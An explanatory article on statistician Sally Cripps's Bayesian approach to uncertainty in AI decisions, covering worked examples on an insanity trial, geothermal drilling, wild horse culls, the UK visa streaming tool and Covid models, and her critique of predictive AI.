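# Sally Cripps on AI decision-making, uncertainty and governance in Australia

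## Who Sally Cripps is and how she classifies uncertainty

Sally Cripps is a statistician who develops machine learning methods for problems where data are scarce. She is a professor of mathematics and statistics at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS) and director of technology at its Human Technology Institute (HTI), which works on the use and regulation of artificial intelligence. She is a Bayesian, meaning she treats a probability as a degree of belief to be revised with new evidence. Her argument about AI builds on that training. AI systems make decisions or help people make them, and very few decisions rest on certain knowledge. Cripps therefore considers an AI system irresponsible if it doesn't account for its own uncertainty in a decision with serious and lasting consequences.

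Before joining HTI, she co-founded and co-directed the Centre for Translational Data Science at the University of Sydney, according to *Sally Cripps*, a biography from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. She also founded and directed Data Analytics for Resources and Environments (DARE), an Australian Research Council training centre. Her last post before HTI was research director for analytics and decision science at Data61, the data science arm of the national science agency CSIRO. Over these years she applied Bayesian methods to social disadvantage, mental health, climate and minerals.

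She joined HTI a month after Ed Husic, then Australia's minister for industry and science, launched it on 18 October 2022. Edward Santow (2022), one of its two founders, gave a speech at the launch. The University of Technology Sydney announced her appointment on 17 November in *HTI appoints renowned data scientist Dr Sally Cripps* (2022). In a statement for the university, she called the superficial use of conventional, data-heavy AI methods "totally inadequate" for complex social, economic and environmental problems, and said she would build "explainable, uncertainty-based tools" instead.

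Cripps leads the technical work at the Human Technology Institute (HTI). The other founder, Nicholas Davis, directs strategy and operations, and Santow directs policy and governance. Santow was Australia's Human Rights Commissioner from 2016 to 2021, according to UN Global Compact Network Australia's *Ed Santow*. HTI still listed all three in these posts in August 2026. Its work on law and corporate governance therefore falls under Santow's title rather than Cripps's, and being one of HTI's leaders does not make her the author of its publications.

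### Bayes' theorem and the insanity trial

In a recorded lecture for students, Cripps (2023), in *Uncertainty*, set out the method on which the rest of her argument depends. Start with something unknown, which statisticians by habit call θ (theta). The *prior* is the probability one gives to a value of θ before seeing new data. The *likelihood* is the probability of the observed data, y, if θ had that value. Bayes' theorem combines them into the *posterior*, the probability of θ once the data are in:

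p(θ | y) = p(y | θ) × p(θ) / p(y)

The vertical bar means "given". The denominator, p(y), is the overall probability of seeing such data across all values of θ. Dividing by it makes the posterior probabilities add up to one.

Her example is the real trial of a person who had tried to assassinate a world leader. Nobody disputed the act. The defence argued that the defendant had schizophrenia and relied on a brain scan that showed atrophy, a wasting of brain tissue. The jury found the defendant not guilty by reason of insanity, which caused a public outcry. Cripps asks how far the evidence supports the diagnosis.

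About 1.5% of the population has schizophrenia, and that is the prior. Atrophy appears in 30% of people with the illness and in 2% of everyone else. Out of 10,000 people, then, 150 have schizophrenia and 45 of those show atrophy, while 197 of the 9,850 people without the illness show it too. A person with atrophy is one of 242, of whom 45 are ill:

0.30 × 0.015 / (0.30 × 0.015 + 0.02 × 0.985) = 0.0045 / 0.0242 ≈ 18.6%

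So the scan multiplies the probability by about twelve and still leaves the diagnosis unlikely. Cripps's own view is that 18.6% would probably be enough for reasonable doubt about guilt. But the defendant also had a sibling with schizophrenia. She takes the chance of having an affected sibling to be 10% for someone with the illness and 1.5% for someone without it. The old posterior of 18.6% now serves as the prior:

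0.10 × 0.186 / (0.10 × 0.186 + 0.015 × 0.814) ≈ 60%

Together, the two pieces of evidence show on the balance of probabilities that the defendant has the illness, although neither would alone. The evidence about the sibling, without the scan, gives a probability of only 9.2%.

The second step assumes, though Cripps does not say so in the lecture, that the scan result and having an affected sibling are independent given the diagnosis. Among people with schizophrenia, atrophy must be equally common in those with and without an affected sibling, and the same must be true among people without schizophrenia. Brain structure and schizophrenia both run in families, so this assumption may not hold. If 4% of healthy people with an affected sibling showed atrophy, instead of 2%, the final figure would fall from 60% to about 43%, and schizophrenia would no longer be more likely than not.

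The inputs also contain a small error. The 10% in her source material is the chance of developing schizophrenia if a close relative has it, so the sibling alone should give 10%, not 9.2%. Correcting this moves the final answer only to about 62%. The prior matters much more. A person who has just tried to kill a head of government is hardly a random draw from the population, and starting at 10% instead of 1.5% would give a final answer above 90%. The example is still useful for teaching because a Bayesian calculation makes its assumptions explicit, so another person can change one and see the effect.

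### Four kinds of uncertainty

The trial has one unknown, with two possible values, and a model that everybody accepts. Most serious decisions are more complicated. Cripps classifies what can be uncertain in *Uncertainty*, an opinion article that shares its title with the lecture. She wrote it with Hugh Durrant-Whyte, then Chief Scientist and Engineer of New South Wales, while she was at Data61 and before HTI existed. The journal *Environmetrics* published it online in August 2022 and in print in 2023.

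*Inherent uncertainty* is unpredictability that would remain even if one knew everything about the process. In her lecture, Cripps gives the example of a coin, where no amount of data will let you predict how the next toss lands. *Parameter uncertainty* is doubt about the quantities inside a model, such as the probability that this coin comes up heads, and it shrinks as the tosses accumulate. *Model uncertainty* is doubt about which model describes the data. Even the usual model of coin tossing assumes that one toss does not affect the next. In other fields the choice of model is much less obvious. For example, two Covid-19 models led to different conclusions about which public health measures worked.

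These three kinds are familiar to statisticians, and a single formula combines them. The probability of some event E, given the data D, is

P(E | D) = Σ_M [ ∫ P(E | D, θ, M) p(θ | D, M) dθ ] p(M | D)

The term P(E | D, θ, M) is the probability of the event if the model M and its parameters θ were known, so it represents the inherent uncertainty. The term p(θ | D, M) is the posterior for the parameters within that model. The integral averages the prediction over all possible parameter values, giving more weight to those the data support. The term p(M | D) is the posterior probability of the model, and the sum Σ averages over all the models under consideration.

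Suppose a coin has come up heads in eight of ten tosses, and before the tosses you considered two models equally plausible, one in which the coin is fair and one in which it has an unknown bias, with every value equally likely. The fair model gives a probability of 0.50 that the next toss is heads. The biased model, averaged over all the biases it allows, gives 0.75. The ten tosses are about twice as probable under the biased model, which raises its posterior probability to 0.67 and lowers the fair model's to 0.33. The averaged prediction is 0.67 × 0.75 + 0.33 × 0.50, or about 0.67. Someone who used only the more probable model would predict 0.75 and be overconfident.

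The boundary between the kinds of uncertainty depends on the model one chooses. In the full *Uncertainty* lecture, Cripps illustrates this with a beachside café that predicts soft drink sales from the temperature. With a hundred days of records, the café knows the slope of the line quite well, but sales still scatter around it because temperature is not the only thing that makes people thirsty. Within that model, the scatter is inherent uncertainty. A model with more variables might explain some of it, but it would have more parameters to estimate, and in her example the total uncertainty does not fall.

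The authors add their own category, *knowledge uncertainty*, for cases with no useful model and often no data, because the phenomenon is new or rare, or because the system is too complex and changeable. Cripps paraphrases it as "I simply don't know". In the lecture she says that probability can represent inherent, parameter and model uncertainty, but not knowledge uncertainty, because we don't know enough to make a probabilistic statement.

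The averaging formula makes it fairly clear why. Someone has to supply the list of models, and the model probabilities must add up to one over that list. If every model on the list is badly wrong, the formula still gives an answer, but it only ranks bad models against each other. Cripps and Durrant-Whyte acknowledge this limit, saying that comparing models is meaningful only when there are grounds to think the list includes a reasonable approximation to the truth.

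A strict subjective Bayesian would rightly object that a person who has to act can always name betting odds, even on a matter they know nothing about. They could reserve 20% for "none of these models". But that option has no likelihood attached, so no observation can change the 20% by Bayes' theorem, and two people who started with different hunches would have no way to converge. The authors worry about this situation, where everyone involved, including scientists, can push opinion as if it were evidence.

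Their remedy is to start with whatever is known, however trivial, and then gather data in sequence, each time choosing the observation expected to be most informative. They measure this by the expected gain in information, which is how far each possible result would shift the current probabilities, weighted by how likely that result is. In the trial, the scan scores 0.0082 on this measure (using natural logarithms) and the sibling 0.0016, so a court that could make only one inquiry should order the scan. In the lecture, Cripps gives 0.0038 for the scan, which doesn't follow from her stated probabilities, but the scan ranks higher with either figure.

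### The wild horses of Kosciuszko

The paper's main example of knowledge uncertainty is the government's decision on how many wild horses to allow in Kosciuszko National Park, a reserve of 6,890 square kilometres in eastern New South Wales. The horses damage the park, but part of the public values them as heritage, and culling them arouses strong feelings. According to Cripps's lecture, Durrant-Whyte led the inquiry behind the management plan, so the paper partly describes its own author's work.

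The 2020 helicopter survey gave a range of 9,000 to 22,000 horses, from which people quoted 14,000. That range is an example of parameter uncertainty. Estimating the harm the horses did was harder. Cripps and Durrant-Whyte knew of no established model for converting a number of horses into an amount of damage. Deer and other invasive animals damage the same ground, and fenced test plots gave only small samples from a very complicated environment. There is now plenty of research on the subject, and the NSW National Parks and Wildlife Service's *Kosciuszko National Park wild horse management* page describes strong scientific evidence of trampled vegetation and eroded waterways. But the decision depended on how much harm 3,000 horses do compared with 6,000, and evidence that horses do harm isn't enough to determine that.

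The authors instead started from the number of horses that people could rehome, about 350 a year. They estimated that a herd of about 3,000 grows by 350 a year, so 3,000 is the largest population that rehoming alone could hold steady. The advantage of this argument is that it needs no model of damage.

The figure of 3,000 depends on a growth rate, however, and the implied rate is about 12% a year. The NSW National Parks and Wildlife Service's *A survey of the wild horse population in Kosciuszko National Park* (2024) records that planners designing the 2024 count assumed 22.5% growth in the park's northern survey block and 8% in the southern one. At the higher rate, rehoming 350 horses a year would hold the herd at only about 1,600, and at the lower rate at about 4,400. The 350 was also optimistic. The Service's official figures show 1,165 horses rehomed between November 2021 and the end of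 2025, fewer than 300 a year, out of 9,198 removed in all. Aerial shooting killed most of the rest. The 3,000 figure is a sensible starting point and remains the official target for mid-2027, but it is an estimate with its own parameter uncertainty.

The next step was to collect better data. Cripps and Durrant-Whyte wrote that drones would replace the periodic helicopter counts, with running totals open to the public, and that deep learning software would track damage in drone images. Expected information gain would then guide what to measure next. This is easier for the count than for the damage, because calculating the gain requires a model that links observations to the unknown quantity. The paper's worked example is drilling for geothermal energy, where the link comes from physics.

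The 2024 count still relied on observers in a helicopter, and the NSW National Parks and Wildlife Service's *A thermal camera survey trial of the wild horse population* (2025) describes the use of thermal cameras on the same flights only as a trial. The Service's *Kosciuszko National Park wild horse population survey October 2023* (2024) gives official estimates of 18,814 horses in 2022 and 17,393 in 2023. The official estimate fell to at most 3,949 in 2024, then rose to between 6,476 and 16,411 in 2025, according to AAP's *New round of culling after brumby population explodes*.

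Culling cannot account for all of that fall, since the planners had already allowed for it and expected 13,050 horses in 2024. The survey report suggested that the horses had learned to avoid the helicopter, or that earlier surveys had counted some of them twice. In the NSW National Parks and Wildlife Service's *Kosciuszko National Park 2025 wild horse abundance estimates peer review reports* (2026), one reviewer warned that the estimate changes greatly depending on which of two standard curves analysts use to describe how the chance of spotting a horse falls with distance. The reviewer wanted the same curve for every year, and called that choice "somewhat Bayesian". Another reviewer noticed that several models fitted almost equally well and asked whether the analysts should have averaged over them, at least when estimating the chance of seeing a horse close to the flight line. This averaging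 is the same as the sum over models in Cripps and Durrant-Whyte's formula, or close to it. Their paper classed uncertainty about the number of horses as parameter uncertainty, but the estimate also depends on the choice of model.

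## Why she says decisions by AI must account for uncertainty

A doubtful horse count matters because somebody has to use it to decide how many horses to remove. Cripps makes the same link between uncertainty and decisions for AI in general. The argument in Cripps's lecture has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems make decisions or help people make them, and some fact that affects the outcome is almost always unknown.
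2. The best decision is the one with the highest expected utility, where utility is a number for how good an outcome is to the person deciding.
3. Expected utility depends on the whole posterior, and not only on the likeliest value of the unknown.
4. So a system that hides its uncertainty can lead to the wrong decision.

In symbols, the best decision is the d that maximises

∫ U(d, θ) p(θ | y) dθ

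Here U(d, θ) is the utility of decision d if the unknown turns out to be θ, and the integral averages it over the posterior.

The third premise has exceptions. The beachside café, for example, must order soft drinks for a hot day. If an unsold bottle costs it as much as a missed sale, and demand is as likely to be above the forecast as below it, the café should order the forecast amount however uncertain the forecast is. But if a missed sale costs three times as much, it should order enough to cover demand on 75% of such days. With a forecast of 100 bottles, that means about 113 bottles if the standard deviation is 20, and about 103 if it is 5. Uncertainty affects the decision when mistakes in one direction are worse than mistakes in the other, as they are for most serious decisions.

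### What a test is worth

Cripps's worked example is a company that wants to drill for geothermal energy in South Australia's Cooper Basin, where hot granite lies four to five kilometres down. About one site in 50 has it, so the prior is 0.02. The company can first analyse a core sample. The analysis is positive at 95% of sites with hot granite and also, wrongly, at 6% of sites without it. After a positive result, the probability of granite is

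0.95 × 0.02 / (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.06 × 0.98) = 0.0190 / 0.0778 ≈ 24%

Drilling costs $100 million, and a successful well earns $700 million. The company gains $600 million if the granite is there and loses $100 million if it isn't. With a 24% chance of granite, the expected profit is 0.24 × 600 − 0.76 × 100, or $68 million. Not drilling earns nothing, so the company should drill, even though it will probably find no granite.

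The core sample itself costs $10 million. Evidence has value, Cripps says, only if some result would change what you do. Without the sample, drilling has an expected loss of $86 million, so the company would stay away. After a negative result the probability of granite is about 0.1%, and it would stay away then too. Only a positive result changes the decision, and that happens 7.78% of the time. The value of the sample is this probability multiplied by the expected profit that follows, which is $71 million before rounding:

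0.0778 × $71 million ≈ $5.5 million

Cripps rounds earlier in the calculation and gets $5.3 million. Either way, the sample isn't worth its price, although the analysis is right about 94% of the time. Even a perfect test would be worth only $12 million, because so few sites have granite. For this test to be worth $10 million, its false positive rate would have to fall from 6% to about 1.4%.

With these numbers, a company that took a positive result as proof of granite would greatly overestimate its expected profit but still be right to drill. If a successful well earned $300 million instead, a figure that isn't in the lecture, the same company would expect a profit of $200 million and drill. At the true probability of 24%, however, drilling has an expected loss of about $27 million, so the company should not drill. The sample would then be worthless, since no result could justify drilling.

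Drilling pays only if the probability of granite exceeds the cost divided by the revenue. That threshold is 14% when the well earns $700 million and 33% when it earns $300 million. False certainty is harmful when the true probability is below the threshold, so a user needs the probability, not just the word "positive".

An autonomous system can also use its uncertainty to decide what to measure next. In a demonstration that Cripps took from a colleague's work, a drone searched a city for pollution hotspots. Under one rule, it flew wherever a reading was expected to reduce its uncertainty most. Under another, it favoured places where pollution was either high or poorly known, and it kept returning to the two real hotspots. Flying at random did much worse than either rule.

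### The UK visa algorithm

Her main example of a system that ignored uncertainty is one the UK Home Office used to sort visa applications. In her account, it predicted whether each applicant was a low, medium or high risk, based partly on past immigration breaches. Applicants predicted to be high risk did not get a visa. Later rounds of the model counted an earlier prediction of high risk as an observed breach.

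Cripps says that the exact model was not public. Her figures come from a simulation in an interactive explainer by the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster. *The "Black box" of algorithms and automated decision-making* (Nickels, 2022) described the explainer when it came out. The simulation has 200 applicants, half from an invented red country and half from an invented blue one, so its results are not refusal rates for any real nationality. At the start, 33% of the red group and 26% of the blue group have past breaches, a gap of seven percentage points. By 2017, after the predictions have fed back into the model, it refuses 43% of red applicants and 20% of blue ones, a gap of 23 points.

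The real system, the Streaming Tool, was simpler than a statistical model that retrains on its own predictions. The UK's immigration inspectorate described it in *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (2017) as a decision tree, a series of yes/no questions that rated each application green, amber or red. An officer then made the decision. In January and February 2017 the Croydon office refused 3.64% of green visit visa applications and 51.41% of red ones, so nearly half the applicants with the worst rating still got a visa. But the inspectors worried that the rating could in effect determine the decision, because officers who saw a red rating might look for evidence that confirmed it.

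There was still a feedback loop. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020), applicants from nationalities on a "suspect" list automatically got a red rating. A nationality could get onto the list by having many "adverse events", which included refused visas as well as real breaches such as overstaying. Red ratings led to more refusals, which helped keep the nationality on the list. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, challenged the tool in court as discriminatory and irrational. Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020), from the charity's own barristers, puts this loop at the centre of the irrationality claim. The Home Office denied discrimination but withdrew the tool in August 2020, before any court could rule.

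In *Visas*, a written answer to Parliament on the department's behalf, Malhotra (2024) also said that neither the Streaming Tool nor its replacement used AI. That doesn't much affect Cripps's argument, because a list of yes/no questions can also use its own past results as inputs.

In the simulation, the fault lay partly in ignored uncertainty, as Cripps says, and partly in the loop. With only 100 people from each country, a gap of seven points would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time even if both countries had the same underlying breach rate. A model that accounted for this uncertainty would have started out with a substantial probability that red applicants were no riskier.

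But the loop is a separate fault. A prediction calculated from old data contains no new evidence, so a correct Bayesian update on it would change nothing. Treating it as an observation counts the old data twice. In the insanity trial, this would be like showing the jury the same brain scan again and calling it a second scan, which would raise the probability of schizophrenia from 18.6% to 77%. Adding error bars to the predictions might slow this process, but it wouldn't turn them into observations.

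The Home Office's loop is harder to classify because it ran through officers' decisions. Officers looked at documents, so a refusal reflected some new evidence as well as the influence of the rating. Two nationalities whose travellers behave identically could still have very different numbers of refusals if only one is on the list. If the rating alone caused the difference between red and green refusals at Croydon, which is an extreme assumption, the listed nationality would receive 14 times as many. The remedy is to count what travellers did after they arrived, which the department could have done for the many red-rated applicants it admitted. Cripps similarly says that data generated by a model must stay anchored to real data. That rule concerns what counts as evidence, so a system could break it even while reporting its uncertainty on every application.

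The replacement did not fully remove the problem. Neal (2023), then the chief inspector, recorded in *An inspection of visit visa operations* that in October 2021 the Home Office brought back a list of nationalities for closer scrutiny, based partly on asylum claims and partly on refusals under the rules on deception. Those refusals are better evidence than refusals in general, but officers who check some nationalities more closely will catch more of their forgeries. Neal still found that the system appeared to comply with equality law. In its reply, the Home Office (2023) made the system permanent and said the report recognised that the Streaming Tool's ethical problems had been "designed out".

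### Two models of lockdown

The visa case involves a single model. To illustrate model uncertainty, Cripps uses two models of Covid-19 from Imperial College London. Both estimated how the effective reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects, changed during the first European epidemics.

In one model, the reproduction number fell in a step whenever a government introduced a measure, such as closing schools, banning events or ordering a lockdown. The modellers used that number to estimate infections and then deaths, which they could check against official counts. Lockdown had by far the largest effect, and they concluded that it had averted about three million deaths. In the other model, the reproduction number depended on how much people moved around, according to Google data. Social distancing had the largest effect in that model.

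The two models fitted the UK's deaths about equally well, but across 13 countries the mobility model fitted much better. Cripps, John Ioannidis, Martin Tanner and colleagues published the comparison in the *Journal of Clinical Epidemiology*. They concluded that the model showing major benefits from lockdown had the worst fit, and that better-fitting models showed little or no benefit. They also warned against drawing causal conclusions from models whose results change so easily.

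The comparison is good evidence that the estimated effect of lockdown depended on the choice of model, and a government that saw only one of them would have been overconfident. It is weaker evidence that lockdowns did little. A lockdown works mainly by keeping people at home, so in a model that already includes mobility, much of the lockdown's effect will appear as an effect of mobility. A better fit to the death counts doesn't show whether people stayed home because of an order or because they were frightened. Cripps is more cautious in the lecture, where she says the conflict doesn't show which model is right, only that decisions this big needed more certainty or a better way to choose between policies.

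### When uncertainty matters most

Cripps doesn't demand the same care for every algorithm. She contrasts two scenarios.

| | Uncertainty matters less | Uncertainty matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Predict what will happen | Understand why it happens |
| Data | Plentiful | Sparse and uncertain |
| Decision | Reversible and repeatable | Hard or impossible to reverse |
| Consequences | Short-lived | Long-term |
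| Who pays for a mistake | The algorithm's developers | The people it targets |
| Her examples | Supermarket prices, image analysis, online advertising | Visas, wild horses, geothermal drilling, government interventions |

In the less serious scenario, ignoring uncertainty leads to worse decisions but probably not to a catastrophe. In the more serious one, she calls it irresponsible AI to ignore uncertainty or fail to quantify it accurately. In the visa case, she applies that term specifically to "treating model generated outputs as observations" while ignoring inherent, parameter and model uncertainty.

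The features in the table don't always occur together. The UK received about 2.5 million visit visa applications a year before the pandemic, so its data were not sparse, but applicants still bore the consequences of mistakes. In geothermal drilling, the company making the decision also bears most of the loss. Who bears the loss is probably the most important feature for policy, because developers who lose money on their own errors already have a reason to measure them.

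This is also the feature that the expected-utility argument explains least. The argument shows that hidden uncertainty can harm the person deciding. Whether accounting for uncertainty protects anyone else depends on whose losses are included in the utility. An immigration department could calculate every probability correctly, give no weight to the cost of wrongly refusing an honest visitor, and refuse large numbers of them. Cripps notes that utility is subjective, and that a real drilling decision should consider more than profit. An argument for responsible AI also needs the moral premise that the losses of the people affected must count.

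### Can a system measure its own uncertainty?

Even a careful system can misjudge how uncertain it should be. The real search for granite in the Cooper Basin had far more unknowns than the lecture's example, including the number of rock layers, their shapes and the density of the rock in each. The researchers used physics to calculate the gravity and other readings that each possible geology would produce at the surface, then compared these with real measurements. No formula gives the posterior for such a problem, so a computer takes a random walk through possible geologies, designed to visit each in proportion to its posterior probability in the long run.

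The rule for choosing a walk's next step shouldn't affect the final answer. But when Richard Scalzo, Cripps and colleagues tried three such rules in 2019, they got very different distributions for the density of the third rock layer. Cripps and Durrant-Whyte report this in their paper and conclude that some or all of the walks had not run long enough to settle. Many different geologies can explain the same readings, so the posterior has several separate peaks. A walk can get stuck near one of them and produce a narrow range of answers, which makes the result seem more certain than it is. Changing the assumed distribution of measurement errors also changed the answer.

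Specialists were working on a well-understood physical problem, and they noticed the failure only because they compared methods. The difficulty grows with the number of parameters, which is one reason it is so hard to get reliable uncertainty estimates from a language model. For Cripps's argument, this means that a stated probability needs testing like any other output. How accurate it must be depends on the decision. In the $700 million drilling example, a positive core sample would still justify drilling even if the prior were as low as one site in 96 instead of one in 50.

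A different objection is that some uncertainty shouldn't be expressed as a number at all. Delacroix, Robinson and colleagues (2025) make this case in *Beyond Quantification*, which is about language models that advise doctors, teachers and lawyers and is not a reply to Cripps. They accept that a 70% chance of a bacterial infection can be useful to a doctor. But suppose a patient keeps coming back with vague, changing complaints that might be signs of domestic abuse. The doctor has to decide whether to ask directly, given the risks of disclosure, and what to write in the record. Delacroix and colleagues call this *hermeneutic* uncertainty, meaning that people can legitimately interpret the same situation in different ways. They contrast it with gaps in knowledge that more information could fill.

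They fear that a system that can convey uncertainty only as percentages will draw attention away from such questions, and that professionals will gradually lose the skill of noticing them. They propose that the members of each profession work out together how their systems should convey uncertainty. Delacroix gave Flynn (2026) an example in *Beyond Quantification*, an interview that shares the paper's title. A family doctor flags an answer that left out key diagnostic tools, then discusses with other doctors how the system should indicate that an answer is incomplete. The position paper offers no experiment to show that percentages weaken professional judgement.

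Cripps concedes part of the point when she says that probability cannot represent knowledge uncertainty. But her fourth category is still a lack of knowledge, which she would remedy by collecting more data, and more data about the patient wouldn't tell the doctor how to weigh the patient's safety against her privacy. A defender of expected utility could reply that this weighing belongs in the utility, not the posterior, and that the doctor must still know how likely abuse is and then judge how bad each mistake would be. That reply works if the doctor already knows how to value the outcomes. But Delacroix and her colleagues think professionals often work out their values while dealing with the case, and Cripps's formula requires the utility before it can be used to choose a decision.

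## Her views on generative AI, scientific discovery and extinction risk

ChatGPT came out in the same month that Cripps's appointment to HTI was announced, and she soon applied her standard for responsible AI to language models. In June 2023 Cripps, Fischer and colleagues including Santow and Davis criticised these models in *The Conversation*, a website where academics write for the public. That November she spoke at a forum of the Royal Society of New South Wales, and UTS published the transcript in *How AI working together with human intelligence can enhance scientific discovery* (2023). She then turned the talk into a paper, *Artificial and human intelligence for scientific discovery* (Cripps, 2024).

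Her criticism therefore concerns the models of 2023. *Learning while doing* (Cripps, Gales and Lopatnikova, 2025) is about social policy and mentions neither language models nor extinction. No later public statement by her on either subject has been found.

### Predictive and causal AI

Cripps divides AI techniques into two classes. *Predictive AI*, which includes language models and image classifiers, is built mainly to predict accurately. It learns associations from large amounts of data and does not distinguish cause from effect. *Causal AI* is built mainly to separate cause from effect, either by encoding a model of the world or by building experiments into the algorithm. She says the classes overlap, since a correct causal model also predicts well. She drew this distinction before ChatGPT was released. In *Spotlight on women in tech* (Donnellan, 2021), a profile from her time at Data61,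 she was already looking forward to a data science that goes beyond prediction to causality.

Her best-known criticism of language models is that they are optimised for fluency rather than accuracy. A model generates text by repeatedly choosing a next word that fits what came before, and a false sentence can fit as well as a true one. In an example she borrows from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a model asked why crushed porcelain is good in breast milk may reply that the porcelain helps balance the milk's nutritional content.

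This was a little too simple even in 2023, because OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT on people's ratings of its answers, and raters tend to mark down errors they notice. Cripps also quotes ChatGPT's statement that it "lacks a true understanding" of its own text, and calls the statement insightful. But if a model's fluency is no sign of accuracy, that statement is no better evidence than the one about porcelain.

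Cripps and colleagues also write in *The Conversation* that language models *interpolate*, meaning they fill gaps between known values, and that this is not creation and does not generate knowledge. When the stakes are high, people making decisions also need to know what causes an outcome and how confident to be about it, and in the authors' view the models help with neither. Cripps and her colleagues also worry that a technique that needs so much data encourages organisations to be careless about privacy and the law.

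Cripps gives the example of an image classifier that assigns a picture of a pig a 91% probability of being a pig. Someone then adds a little noise, chosen to cause an error, and the classifier labels the picture an airliner. Its probabilities therefore can't be trusted on inputs that someone has tampered with.

Some techniques fall between the classes. A *physics-informed neural network* learns from data, but its training also penalises answers that break a known physical law. The quantity that training tries to make small is a weighted sum:

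L = w₁ × L_data + w₂ × L_physics

L_data measures how badly the network fits the observations, and L_physics measures how badly it violates the law. Cripps compares them to the likelihood and the prior in Bayes' theorem. Her reservations are that the L_physics penalty discourages violations of the law without ruling them out, and that the finished network is still hard to interpret.

### The robot on the Moon

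Her alternative starts from what a system does not know. In *The Conversation*, the authors imagine a robot sent to find out what the Moon's surface looks like. Its designers give it a prior belief about the surface and a measure of confidence in that belief. The robot goes in the direction where it expects to learn most, records what it sees, updates its belief and chooses its next direction.

Suppose the robot assigns a 95% probability to the plain on its left being dust, and equal probabilities to the crater on its right being dust or rock. If one look would settle either question, the expected information gain, using natural logarithms, is 0.69 for the crater and 0.20 for the plain, so the robot should go to the crater. A government's problem is harder because it needs facts that could change a decision, and the most surprising fact may not change any.

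The 2024 paper develops this into a cycle of six steps:

1. Define the problem as a question about an unknown causal structure, G, and the strengths of its links, θ.
2. Express current beliefs as a prior, p(G, θ). Language models can help by summarising what people already know, and experts and communities can add their own judgements.
3. Gather the data expected to reduce uncertainty about G and θ the most.
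4. Build a model that gives the likelihood of those data under each possible structure.
5. Update the beliefs by Bayes' theorem.
6. Choose the action with the highest expected utility, and repeat the cycle as new information arrives.

Importantly, the causal structure G is itself uncertain. A scientist who builds known equations for coral growth into a model in effect gives one causal structure a probability of 1, and can learn only the strengths of its links. Cripps wants the system to learn the structure too. She also wants people "at-the-helm", with affected communities helping to design the system. The paper calls the cycle a conceptual framework and does not report a discovery made by running all six steps.

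### What a causal graph can show

*Bayesian network modelling to identify on-ramps to childhood obesity* (Zhu, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) is the closest thing to a worked example of learning G. The team, which included Cripps, used a national survey that has followed two groups of about 5,000 Australian children each. They looked for the causal graph connecting about 25 factors, including family income, parents' schooling, sleep and diet. Each factor is a point in the graph, and an arrow from one to another means that the first influences the second. The arrows cannot form a loop.

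With 25 factors there are at least 2³⁰⁰ possible graphs, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The researchers therefore used the same kind of random walk as in the search for granite in the Cooper Basin to sample graphs. They ran it separately on 12 snapshots of the children at different ages. In every snapshot, at least 99.6% of the sampled graphs had a path from the family's socio-economic status or the parents' schooling, through the parents' weight, to the child's weight.

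An ordinary regression on the same few factors found only the direct link between the parents' weight and the child's. The graph also shows the factors behind the parents' weight, which Cripps uses to explain why programmes aimed at diet and exercise have had disappointing results. She says the graph "clearly shows" that childhood obesity is a by-product of social disadvantage.

That goes too far, because near-certainty that a path exists does not show how strong it is. In the graph for ages eight to nine, raising a family's socio-economic status by one standard deviation lowers the child's body mass index by 0.062 standard deviations. The average overweight child in that group was about 1.5 standard deviations above the average child of normal weight, so this effect is about 4% of the gap. Moving up one step on a three-point scale of how actively a child spends free time lowers the index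 by 0.118.

The direction of the arrows is also less certain than it looks. Consider two graphs:

status → parent's weight → child's weight

status ← parent's weight → child's weight

Both graphs imply that status and the child's weight are related overall, but unrelated among families whose parents weigh the same. Survey data on these three factors alone therefore cannot show which graph is right. The difference matters for policy, because making a family better off will affect the child's weight only if the top graph is right. Zhu and colleagues narrowed the choice by having experts forbid arrows they considered illogical, so some of the causal direction comes from the experts and not from the data.

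Another problem is that the survey omits some factors, such as the genes parents and children share, which could explain much of the link between their weights. Cripps accepts both limits in her paper and says that only an experiment can confirm a cause. If researchers raised the incomes of randomly chosen families and their children's weight changed, they would know that income was a cause.

HTI's Thrive programme uses the same approach to study whether students finish school. It began in 2023 with Western Sydney University and the New South Wales education department, and Cripps leads the UTS team. Its main finding so far is that a sense of belonging at school is central to whether students complete Year 12, the last year of school. In UTS's *There's a mathematical formula for finishing school well* (2025), Cripps credits the mathematics with revealing this finding. Cripps and colleagues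 reported that belonging at ages 12 to 13 was a stronger driver of academic success than efforts to improve attendance.

This causal graph also relies on observational data from the same national survey, so the same doubts apply. For instance, a student who is already doing well may feel more at home at school. In a flyer on the programme, UTS (2026) describes work with four high schools, including projects that use libraries as safe places to socialise. Neither the flyer nor UTS's *Thrive project helping all young Australians finish school well* (2026), posted in August, reports a measured effect on students.

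Cripps's argument calls for an experiment, probably a *Bayesian adaptive trial*, which Cripps, Lopatnikova and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Bayesian Adaptive Trials for Social Policy*. In an ordinary trial, researchers usually wait until the end to compare results, but in an adaptive trial they update their beliefs as results arrive and change the programme while it is still running. Such a trial could test whether raising belonging raises completion, but someone must first find a reliable way to raise belonging, and Cripps and her co-authors concede that the evidence on this is inconsistent.

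### "Not game changers"

In the 2024 paper, Cripps says that predictive AI models "are not game changers in scientific discovery" because they contain no model of the world and handle uncertainty badly or not at all. They can read a carbonised Roman scroll without any knowledge of Greek, or predict how stars will move without revealing the law of gravity. In the talk, she said that causal AI would not be a game changer on its own either, and that the real change would come from combining it with predictive AI.

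The results of 2026 are hard to reconcile with this. In November AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. On 2 December Anthropic posted a paper by its model Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem. The question was whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself. Claude built a counterexample, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), from *Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, and computer proof checkers accepted a formal version.

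Mathematicians had tried for decades to solve these problems, so it is no longer plausible that language models only fill gaps between things people already know. If mathematics counts as science, Cripps's general claim is now false. Her reasons for it also look weaker, because the models made these discoveries despite whatever they lacked in 2026.

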